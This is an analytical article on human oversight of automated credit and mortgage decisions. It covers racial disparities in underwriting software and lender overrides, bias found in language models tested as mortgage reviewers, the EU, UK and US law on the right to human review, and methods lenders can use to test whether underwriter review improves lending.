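Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of handling uncertain predictions. The software can hide the prediction, so that the reviewer decides unaided, or show it with a yellow warning flag. They object to hiding it because applicants from under-represented groups would more often face a slower process whose result depends on the individual reviewer, and because even an uncertain prediction contains some information. They prefer the flag, mainly on legal grounds, but accept that it may not improve decisions. A reviewer might treat the flag as a reason to decline someone the model would approve.

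Their lending case is hypothetical, and the result depends on how a lender measures uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues use a measure that is highest when the predicted probability is 50 per cent. By that measure, the applicants at 30 per cent in the example are more uncertain than those with thin files at 8.8 per cent, although the model has much more data on the first group.

Some of the extra uncertainty may come from flaws in the model. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate across all applicants but poorly calibrated for one group, a problem a lender can check for and correct. Better data can also help. Fannie Mae's software now considers rent payments, which it did not do in 2018 and 2019.

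Referral rates can differ by race. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that can't use race or neighbourhood. In the 2024 working paper, which covers nearly 9 million applications, the software did not recommend acceptance for 14 per cent of Black applicants, 7 per cent of Hispanic applicants, and 5 per cent of White and Asian applicants. Some of these applicants were ineligible for the loan programme, but many would have needed manual underwriting.

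Most of the difference reflects recorded risk. Black applicants had an average credit score of 685, compared with 726 for White applicants, and higher debts relative to their incomes. The gap between Black and White applicants is 8.5 percentage points overall, but 1.5 points among applicants with similar recorded characteristics.

### How lenders decided similar applications

Lenders don't have to follow the software's recommendation. They denied 18 per cent of Black applicants and 8 per cent of White applicants. Bhutta and colleagues adjusted for the recommendation and for credit score, debts, income, loan size, lender, county and month. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often lenders denied each group than White applicants. The last row shows the unexplained gap in the software's own recommendations.

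| Comparison with White applicants | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender denials, unadjusted | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted for the software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Adjusted for recorded risk as well | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software's recommendations, adjusted for recorded risk | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The remaining gaps of 1 to 2 points are much smaller than the gap of about 8 points that Munnell and colleagues found in a similar study of lending in the early 1990s.

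Overrides in both directions contributed to the gaps. Lenders denied about 7 per cent of the applicants the software recommended accepting, and in this group they denied Black applicants 1.8 percentage points more often than comparable White ones. They approved about 40 per cent of those it did not recommend accepting, but here they denied Black applicants 3.0 points more often than comparable White ones.

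Bhutta and colleagues argue that even these gaps overstate discrimination, which they define as treating applicants with identical risk factors differently because of race. The software uses facts missing from their data, such as cash reserves. Its results show a gap for Black applicants that their data can't explain, which suggests that the missing facts differ by race. Lenders may also apply stricter standards to such facts than the software does.

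To test this, they ranked lenders by how often they denied White applicants with similar recorded risk. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 0.7 points at the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third. Government-backed loans from stricter lenders had fewer early missed payments, so those lenders' standards seem to have screened out some real risk.

This is good evidence that strictness matters, but it doesn't rule out discrimination. Strict lenders turn down more borderline applicants, so the gap would also be larger at those lenders if their staff were slightly harsher on Black borderline applicants. The hidden facts that the software considers can't explain much of the gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software treated them almost the same as similar White applicants. Lenders often attributed the extra denials in these groups to incomplete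 applications or information they couldn't verify.

The unexplained gap for Black applicants was about 3.9 points at online "fintech" lenders, compared with 2.0 at others, so face-to-face prejudice is not an obvious explanation either.

### Gaps that close by the end of the month

Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, used the same type of data for 2018 to 2022 but looked at when in the month lenders decided. After adjusting for recorded risk and the software's recommendation, they found that Black applicants' approval rate was 2.4 percentage points below White applicants' in the first week of the month. The gap fell to about 1.6 points in the middle weeks and zero in the last week.

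They attribute much of this to loan officers' targets. Officers often have monthly volume quotas, so closing a loan on the 31st rather than the next day may help an officer keep their job. Officers don't make the final decision, but they can chase a missing document or get an error in a credit report corrected. The gap closed by up to 1 point more among officers who had lent less than most of their colleagues in the previous month, and by about 1 point more at lenders where poor performers were most likely to leave.

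The mix of applicants stays much the same throughout the month, so if the gap reflected hidden risk, it should not disappear in the last week. In an older sample of loans from 1994 to 2018, loans made to Black borrowers in the last week also tended to perform relatively better. Giacoletti and colleagues therefore think that lenders miss good borrowers earlier in the month.

The data record when a loan closed, not when the underwriter approved it, which weakens this evidence. Suppose lenders approve 1,000 applicants and decline 100 in each of two groups, with 25 declines a week in each group. Among White borrowers, 200 loans close in the first week and 400 in the last. Delays shift some Black borrowers' closings, so 170 close in the first week and 430 in the last. The measured approval rate in the first week is then 88.9 per cent for White applicants and 87.2 per cent for Black applicants.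 In the last week, the rates are 94.1 and 94.5 per cent. A gap seems to appear in the first week and close by the last, although lenders approved the same share of both groups.

Giacoletti and colleagues tested whether borrowers close late to reduce the interest they owe up front, a median saving of about $460. Borrowers with more to save were more likely to close in the last week, but Black borrowers responded no more strongly to the saving than others. The gap also shrank by 2.1 points on refinancing, where borrowers don't have to time a house move. The researchers estimate that borrowers' preferences explain less than half of the change. These tests don't rule out paperwork delays, though, and an officer under pressure may simply be rushing to close delayed loans.

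The estimates in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* are also smaller than those in the 2021 version it supersedes, *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*. The earlier version put the effect of officers' subjective judgement at 3.5 to 5 per cent and attributed at least half of the observed approval gap to it.

The two groups now disagree more about the cause of the gap than about its size. Giacoletti and colleagues find a gap of roughly 1 to 1.5 points when averaged over the month, close to Bhutta and colleagues' estimate. Bhutta and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to risk that outsiders can't see, while Giacoletti and colleagues think more effort from loan officers would remove much of it. A lender could help settle the question by repeating the comparison with its own records, using the dates of underwriters' decisions.

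### Paperwork, delay and help from loan officers

Under either explanation, applicants may still get unequal help with their applications. Using a national survey of people who had recently obtained mortgages, Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers were 9.6 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays, and 4.5 points more likely to have postponed the closing date. The averages for all borrowers were 21 and 16 per cent respectively. Giacoletti and colleagues used the same survey and found that Black borrowers more often had to correct credit errors, get a second appraisal or deal with unexpected terms at closing.

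The survey leaves out everyone who failed to get a loan, and both studies of denials leave out applicants who withdrew. If delays make more Black applicants withdraw, the denial figures don't count them. Lenders should therefore compare waiting times, document requests and withdrawals between groups, as well as approvals.

A loan officer's race seems to make some difference to how minority applicants are treated. A World Bank blog post describes research that inferred the race of US mortgage officers from their names. Minority applicants were 1.6 per cent less likely to be rejected when a minority officer handled the application instead of a White one. The figure was 4.2 per cent for Asian applicants with an Asian officer and 1.8 per cent for Hispanic applicants with a Hispanic officer. Within the same lender and county, minority officers also made 23.1 per cent more loans to minority borrowers.

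This could reflect prejudice among White officers, favouritism among minority officers, or better communication. Bhutta and colleagues cite research by Frame and colleagues (2022) in which minority applicants were more likely to complete their applications when paired with a minority officer, which fits the communication explanation. The researchers in the World Bank post also found that automated underwriting increased White officers' lending to minority borrowers but reduced the advantage of having a minority officer. The researchers think automation improved minority borrowers' access to credit overall, because most officers are White.

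### Reviewers who follow a discriminatory recommendation

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that tested whether reviewers would notice and correct a discriminatory model. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

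The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending task, each received 100 units of experimental money, which the researchers tripled, and could return any amount to the lender. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They were paid according to how much one of their chosen applicants returned in the lending task, or how many sums the applicant solved in the hiring task.

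About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and participants who used it discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

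Even when the software clearly recommended one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation, but the researchers had no separate sample for testing the models, so the models may look more accurate than they were. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

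A trust game is a poor substitute for a loan, since applicants had no contract or credit record to protect. The generic lending model was also more accurate than the fair one (92 per cent against 85), so participants had a financial reason to follow it. Lenders' staff may have a similar reason if their pay depends on repayment. Staff would also be less likely than the participants to notice discrimination, because few lenders would show them a model that openly used gender.

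### Language models as mortgage reviewers

A language model that reviews applications or drafts case files could introduce bias of its own. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real mortgage applications, each in six versions that varied the credit score and the applicant's stated race (Black or White).

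The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants, an effect as large as a 120-point drop in credit score. Among applicants with low credit scores, the gap was 13.3 percentage points. The model also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Telling it to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap to 0.14 percentage points.

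The researchers also tested versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all much older than the models lenders can use now. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest approval gap, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 had almost none. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025) reported disparities across several generations of models from three companies.

Lenders are unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, so hints such as names and places matter more. In January 2026 slides for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Price and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was only 1.3 points when a name suggested the applicant's race. When only the city suggested it, the gap was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. Interest rates were still 0.10 points higher in the name case and 0.06 points higher in the city case.

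Simple instructions to avoid bias worked less well in some later tests. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on real applications, comparing versions set in White and minority neighbourhoods. The instructions did not consistently reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them. When a model denied both versions of an application, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for the minority neighbourhood. This happened even with a model that had almost no gap in its decisions. An underwriter who read those reasons in a case file could get a worse impression of the applicant from the minority neighbourhood, even if the two applicants were otherwise identical.

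*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of invented applications with Black and White names and finds bias inside models whose decisions look fair. A lender that retrains such a model or changes its instructions should therefore test it again.

Models may also treat applicants unequally when they check documents. *In a New Test, AI Mortgage Assistants Got Nearly 1 in 4 Answers Wrong* (Conte, 2026) reports on a Columbia University test of three leading general-purpose models. When asked which deposits in a bank statement could be of foreign origin, the models flagged 13.3 per cent of those linked to English names and 77 per cent of those linked to non-English names. If each flag led to a request for proof, applicants with non-English names would face far more paperwork before anyone had judged their credit. A lender could test for this by swapping the names in old files and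 checking whether the software's document requests and recommendations change.

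## What the law requires of human review in lending

Lenders mostly refer borderline applications to underwriters, but legal rights to human review matter most to applicants whom the software declines outright. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month, automatically approves 6,000, refers 2,500 to underwriters and automatically declines 1,500. In the European Union, the 1,500 declined applicants can ask for a person to review their case.

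UK law gives applicants a similar right. US federal law gives them no general right to a human decision, but lenders must tell them why they were refused. None of these general laws requires lenders to refer borderline applications, although a particular loan programme may, as the FHA's does.

### Automatic declines under EU data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

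The Article works as a ban, so it protects applicants even if they never object. A lender may still decline people automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

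This leaves the lender two ways to handle its 1,500 monthly declines. It can have a person properly assess each one before it takes effect, so that the decision is no longer solely automated. Or it can let software decline the applications under one of the exceptions and have a person review the decision for applicants who ask. If a tenth ask, that means 150 reviews a month instead of 1,500.

The second way is cheaper but legally less certain, because lenders and regulators can disagree about what is "necessary". A lender that receives thousands of small online applications a day has a better argument that automation is necessary than one that receives 20 mortgage applications a week, which its staff could read. Consent must be freely given, so a lender that relies on it should probably offer a human decision to people who refuse.

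Automatic approvals can also fall under Article 22, but applicants rarely have a reason to contest them. Counteroffers are more likely to cause disputes, because a much smaller loan or a higher rate can matter a great deal to the applicant. Article 22 protects individuals, including sole traders, but not companies.

### When the credit score is itself the decision

Many lenders use scores from an outside credit bureau. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether producing such a score can be an automated decision. The German bureau SCHUFA had passed negative information about a woman to a lender that then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

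The Court held that producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bureau would then not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank generally could not explain a method it did not know.

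If a lender's staff refuse nearly everyone below a certain bureau score, the bureau is making automated decisions, even if an employee signs each refusal. If underwriters reassess these applicants and approve a good share of them, the score is less likely to count as the decision. The ruling sets no approval rate that separates the two cases.

The case concerned a score calculated by another company. A lender that calculates its own score already has the information needed to explain it, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court does not arise. But the Court read "decision" broadly, so a lender would take a risk by treating its own score as only a preparatory step if its staff passed the result on unchanged.

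In February 2025, the Court ruled on a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Case C-203/22). It held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. Providing a mathematical formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell applicants how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the application would have passed with €3,000 less debt. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's right to an explanation.

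### A wider right for consumer borrowers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) creates a right to human intervention specifically for consumer credit. EU countries had to apply it through their own laws from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

Under the directive, an applicant has this right whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. This is much broader than Article 22, which covers only solely automated decisions. An applicant can therefore ask for a review even if an underwriter looked at the score and then declined the application.

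The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also tell them about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

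The directive does not require a different person to carry out the review, but a second person would be a sensible choice because an underwriter who has just declined an application may be reluctant to change the decision. The preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, says that a request for review should not necessarily lead to credit.

This is how the two laws apply to a consumer loan:

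| Outcome | Article 22 of the GDPR | Consumer credit directive |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic decline | Applies; the lender needs an exception | Right to an explanation and review |
| Decline after an underwriter reassesses the case | Normally does not apply | Same right, if the assessment involved software |
| Decline that an underwriter only signs | Probably applies | Same right |
| Automatic approval | Can apply, but is seldom disputed | Same right, but applicants seldom need it |

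The directive also limits what an underwriter may do with soft information. The assessment must use relevant and accurate information, appropriately verified by the lender. It may not use health data or information from social networks, or rely on credit history alone. An underwriter who phones an applicant can ask about a new job, but can't consider a cancer diagnosis the applicant mentions.

Low-side overrides are also limited, because a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations in the agreement. A lender that later finds it assessed a borrower incorrectly can't cancel the loan or worsen its terms for that reason, unless the borrower knowingly hid or falsified information. This gives lenders a reason to check automatic approvals too.

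### Whether a sign-off is enough

The EU's data-protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), explains why token gestures are common. The EDPS oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The paper doesn't interpret the law, so it can't settle whether a particular review satisfies Article 22, but it can help readers judge whether the reviewer had any real influence.

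A decision supervised by a person is still in effect automated if that person accepts the result mainly because a computer produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

Expertise does not always protect reviewers from being misled by automated suggestions. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. In another study, with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did more harm when they came with simple explanations. The microloan experiments described earlier found that explanations could help evaluators who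 had plenty of other information. Because explanations can help or harm, a lender should not rely on an explanation alone to make a review meaningful.

A reviewer may also be unable to overrule an automated decision in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets were based on volume.

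The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the result, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. Suppose an underwriter has to review 200 automatic declines in a seven-hour day, about one every two minutes. The screen shows the score and the recommendation but not the applicant's bank statements. Confirming a decline takes one click, while overriding it takes a written case and a manager's signature. The lender pays a bonus for each file closed.

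This underwriter has a button for intervening but meets none of the other three conditions, so a regulator or court would have good grounds for treating these declines as solely automated. The salaried risk managers in Berg's study could question the loan officer and reject the loan, which would make their decisions much harder to treat that way. The Joint Research Centre experiment shows that even reviewers who are free to disagree may follow a discriminatory recommendation.

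The override rate alone does not show whether a review is more than nominal. If underwriters change only 5 of 1,000 declines, they may be rubber-stamping them, or the model may be right about nearly all of them. A high rate is also inconclusive, since a reviewer who changes many decisions at random would have one too. The lender needs other evidence, such as how long reviewers spent, which documents they opened, what questions they asked and whether they gave reasons of their own.

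Strict monthly limits on overrides also create a legal problem. Once an underwriter has used up the allowance, they cannot override the decision on the next applicant, so that review is only nominal, even if they reviewed earlier cases properly.

Passing a contested decline to a language model would not satisfy a right to human intervention, however accurate the model was.

### The AI Act's oversight duties from December 2027

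The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as a high-risk use of AI. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Systems that private lenders are already using by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. A lender that introduces a new model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting these duties. Replacing the model with a different type would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether routine retraining on recent repayment data would. The GDPR and the consumer credit directive apply in the meantime, including to simple sets of rules that may not count as AI.

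The main design duty is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's text as amended in July 2026. A high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the law, they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

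Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a person to review every application. A lender could therefore keep automatic decisions if staff monitored the system's results and could intervene. The article requires two people to confirm results separately only for certain biometric identification systems.

The company that supplies a system has different duties from the lender that uses it. Under *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, the lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for automation bias as unevenly divided, since the Act requires suppliers to make it possible for the people overseeing a system to be aware of the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen,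 but the lender decides how long an underwriter has for each case. A lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

### The UK's looser rule on automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. The new articles remove the general ban on solely automated decisions, so a lender can make such decisions about credit without showing that they are necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented. The lender still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

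Applicants keep most of their practical rights. The lender must give them information about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A UK lender therefore needs a working review process for the 1,500 automatic declines in the example, but has less need to justify automating them.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful has to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes credit scoring. Quickly signing off a decline based on a credit score is therefore risky in Britain too. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account, but it does not bind them, because the Court of Justice issued it after the UK had left the EU.

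The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, addressed the same problem in its guidance on AI and data protection. It says reviewers should weigh up the recommendation, consider all the available data and have the authority and competence to go against it. That guidance predates the Act, so a lender should follow any newer guidance on Articles 22A to 22D where the two differ.

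### Reasons and discrimination in US law

General federal law allows US lenders to decline applicants by software without offering a human review. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, and a statement that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

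The official commentary on Regulation B covers the reasons a lender must give for declining an application, including one referred to an underwriter. If the lender declines the application on the score alone, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the application passes the scoring stage but an underwriter then declines it, the reasons must come from the underwriter's assessment. If the application falls in a "gray band" between automatic approval and automatic decline, and an underwriter then declines it, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment. The lender should seldom need to give more than four reasons in total.

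A lender has to record why the underwriter declined a referred applicant. Suppose an applicant is referred because of high card balances, and the underwriter then declines the loan because a payslip does not support the stated income. A decline letter that mentions only the card balances would be incomplete, and the applicant might pay off the cards without fixing the problem that led to the decline.

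The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to notify applicants when they refuse credit because of information in a credit report. The notice must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell applicants that they can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. The bureau must generally investigate a dispute, but the lender does not have to reconsider its decision, so an applicant who wants a new decision may have to apply again.

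Federal law also bans discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age at every stage of the process. If staff helped White applicants replace missing documents but let similar Black applicants be declined, the lender could not use a neutral score as a defence. The law is less settled on practices that harm one group more without intent to discriminate. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed removing liability for such effects under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court accepted claims of this kind in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers home loans.

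Bank supervisors are more concerned with whether the model works. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have qualified people challenge their models critically and to track overrides. They took overrides that were frequent or consistently successful as a sign that the model needed work. The guidance gives a declined applicant no right to be heard. US regulators have been revising the discrimination rules and the model-risk guidance since 2025, so lenders need to check the current texts.

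### Better lending and the right to be heard

The duties to assess borrowers thoroughly and to test models are meant to support lending quality, but the law defines quality differently from lenders. The EU directive requires lenders to assess borrowers in the consumer's interest, so profit does not justify a loan that the borrower probably can't repay. Suppose a lender earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, because its fees are high and it recovers most of its money. It would profit on average from lending to applicants with a 55 per cent chance of default. The directive would not allow these loans, because the borrowers are more likely to default than to repay.

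The rights to human intervention and to contest a decision protect applicants' ability to be heard. American rules on giving reasons for credit decisions help applicants correct an error or improve a later application, but they do not require lenders to hear an applicant's case. The AI Act's oversight duties cover both risks to fundamental rights and malfunctions of the system.

A review done for the applicant's benefit may cost the lender more than it earns. Suppose, as before, that the lender earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $5,400 on a default. If 100 declined applicants ask for a review and each review costs $20, the total cost is $2,000. The reviewer finds that 6 of them were declined because of wrong data and have a default probability of 5 per cent. Lending to those 6 earns an average of $300 each, or $1,800 in all, which is $200 less than the reviews cost. A lender concerned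 only with profit would stop offering these reviews, but in the EU and the UK it must provide them.

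## Measuring whether review improves a lender's own decisions

A lender has to run its own test to find out whether its reviews are worth paying for. It can't rely on a study of another lender's underwriters, because the answer depends on its own model, staff and applicants.

### Fewer defaults but worse lending

Suppose a lender randomly assigns each referred application to its model or its underwriters. As before, it earns $600 on a repaid loan, loses $5,400 on a default and pays $20 for each review. The table shows what the model and two teams of underwriters might do with 1,000 applications each.

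| Who decides | Approved | Default rate | Repaid | Defaulted | Profit after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 800 | 7% | 744 | 56 | $144,000 |
| Team A | 600 | 5% | 570 | 30 | $160,000 |
| Team B | 600 | 6% | 564 | 36 | $124,000 |

Both teams have a lower default rate than the model, but only Team A earns more. Team B approves 20 fewer defaulters than the model, which saves $108,000, but it also turns away 180 more good payers, which loses the same amount. The lender is therefore worse off by the $20,000 it spent on reviews.

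The lender should therefore compare profit per application, counting zero for applicants who are declined or who leave while they wait, and subtracting the cost of each review.

### The holdout test

The first step is to record whether the model would approve or decline each referred application before an underwriter opens it. This requires a single cut-off, such as the break-even default probability of 10 per cent. The record should include the default probability, the loan terms and the version of the model. If staff reconstruct the decision a year later, they may use a newer model or corrected data, which will make the software look better than it was.

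The lender then lets the model decide a small random share of the review band, perhaps 10 per cent. These applications form the holdout group, which underwriters never assess for risk. The FDIC describes card lenders doing something similar with existing accounts, testing a "challenger" strategy on some while the current "champion" strategy continues on the rest.

Software should make the draw, so that staff can't steer difficult cases into one group. Clerks should check documents and identity the same way for both groups, or the test will mix the value of judging risk with the value of finding missing payslips. If a manager takes an application out of the holdout group, or a declined applicant uses a legal right to human review, the lender should still count the application in its assigned group, because moving it would make the groups less alike.

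The test shows which method earns more and how the two methods' mistakes differ, even though nobody sees how declined applicants would have repaid. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove this for decisions of this kind in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and apply it to judges setting bail. In lending, random assignment gives both groups about the same number of applicants who would repay. If the model approves 744 of them and Team A approves 570, Team A must have turned away about 174 more than the model did. The lender still doesn't know how many good payers the model or Team A turned away in total.

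The calculation of mistakes assumes that who makes the decision affects repayment only through whether the loan is approved. This assumption fails if underwriters also reduce loan amounts or change interest rates. The profit comparison remains valid, but it then also measures the effect of the new terms.

### Approving some declined applicants at random

To find the share of good payers (*g*) and of future defaulters (*b*) that underwriters approve, the lender has to learn whether some declined applicants would have repaid. It can do this by lending to a few of them, chosen at random after the underwriter's decision.

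Team A declines 400 of its 1,000 applicants. Suppose the software approves 5 per cent of these, or 20 people, and 16 repay while 4 default. Each stands for 20 declined applicants, so the 400 contained about 320 good payers and 80 defaulters. Team A also approved 570 good payers and 30 defaulters, so its 1,000 applicants included about 890 good payers and 110 defaulters. For Team A, *g* is 570 ÷ 890, or 64 per cent, and *b* is 30 ÷ 110, or 27 per cent. The holdout group should contain about as many of each, so the model's *g* is 744 ÷ 890, or 84 per cent, and its *b* is 56 ÷ 110, or 51 per cent. With enough loans, the lender can repeat this for each range of scores and use the results to reset its cut-offs.

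Twenty loans are far too few in practice. With 4 defaults out of 20, the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. About 250 loans would give a range of 5 points either side of 20 per cent. At an average loss of $600 each, they would cost the lender about $150,000. A lender that only wants to know whether review pays can skip this step and rely on the holdout group.

Choosing the loans carefully can reduce the cost. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) hid the outcomes of loans whose repayment was known, then measured how much uncertainty about a model's largest errors remained as some outcomes were recovered. Recovering about 16 per cent of the outcomes at random removed 16 per cent of the uncertainty, while recovering the most informative ones instead removed a median of 61 per cent. A lender could do this by approving a larger share of declined applicants near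 the break-even point, where the results might change a cut-off, and very few of the riskiest. It would still have to choose at random within each range of scores and weight each loan by the number of applicants it represents.

### Two lenders that did it

First Macro Bank, a rural bank near Manila, randomised approvals in the middle of its score range in 2006 and 2007. Its software rejected applicants who scored below 31 out of 100 and approved those who scored above 59 (Karlan and Zinman, 2011, *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*). It decided the 1,601 applications in between at random, with a 60 per cent chance of approval for scores up to 45 and an 85 per cent chance for higher scores. Loan officers saw only "approve" or "reject", and neither they nor the applicants knew that the decisions were partly random. The bank saw this partly as a controlled way to test its cut-offs. PEDL's *Direct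 and Indirect Impacts of Credit Scoring for SMEs* describes a similar trial of small-business loans at another Philippine bank.

Of the 1,272 applicants the software approved, 351 never got a loan. Some withdrew, and others failed a later check of their details. The researchers kept them in the approved group, for the same reason that a lender should keep every application in the group the draw assigned it to.

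A South African lender had more trouble getting staff to cooperate. In 2004 its loan officers sorted the applicants they had declined into clearly unsuitable and marginal. Software then randomly selected 325 of the 787 marginal applicants for approval. The officers' pay discouraged risk, and they made the loan in only 53 per cent of these cases, as Karlan and Zinman (2007) report in *Expanding Credit Access*. Borrowers repaid 71.5 per cent of the resulting loans in full, compared with 76.4 per cent of ordinary first loans. At an annual interest rate of 200 per cent, the extra loans still earned about $32 each.

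That profit is for the 172 applicants whom officers agreed to accept after a second look, and the other 153 might have done worse. A lender that wants to learn about all its declines should make the approval binding and leave test loans out of underwriters' default records.

### Whether random approval is fair to applicants

Random approval gives loans to some people who an underwriter thought would struggle to repay them. Those who default may face debt collection and find it harder to borrow again. The FDIC considers it "potentially detrimental" to lend to people merely to improve a model when the lender would otherwise have declined them.

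The two experiments give mixed evidence on whether an extra loan helps the borrower. In South Africa, applicants assigned to approval were more likely to have kept their jobs 6 to 12 months later, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, but reported worse mental health. In the Philippines, those assigned to approval had fewer businesses and employees after 11 to 22 months and slightly lower well-being, but were better able to cope with emergencies.

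A lender can limit the harm by excluding some applicants from the draw. The South African officers excluded 705, for reasons such as suspected fraud or too much debt. The lender can also offer test borrowers smaller loans and let them reschedule without penalty if they fall behind. But smaller loans may be easier to repay, so the results would be less informative about loans of the usual size. In the EU, the lender must exclude anyone whose assessment doesn't indicate that they are likely to meet the terms of the loan.

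The applicants in both experiments did not know about the draw. A lender could be more open by telling applicants in general terms that it tests its decisions, which would be unlikely to spoil the result if nobody knew which applications were involved.

### What an override table leaves out

Many lenders judge their underwriters by a table of overrides. For Team A, the table might look like this:

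| Model | Team A | Applications | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 560 | 22 |
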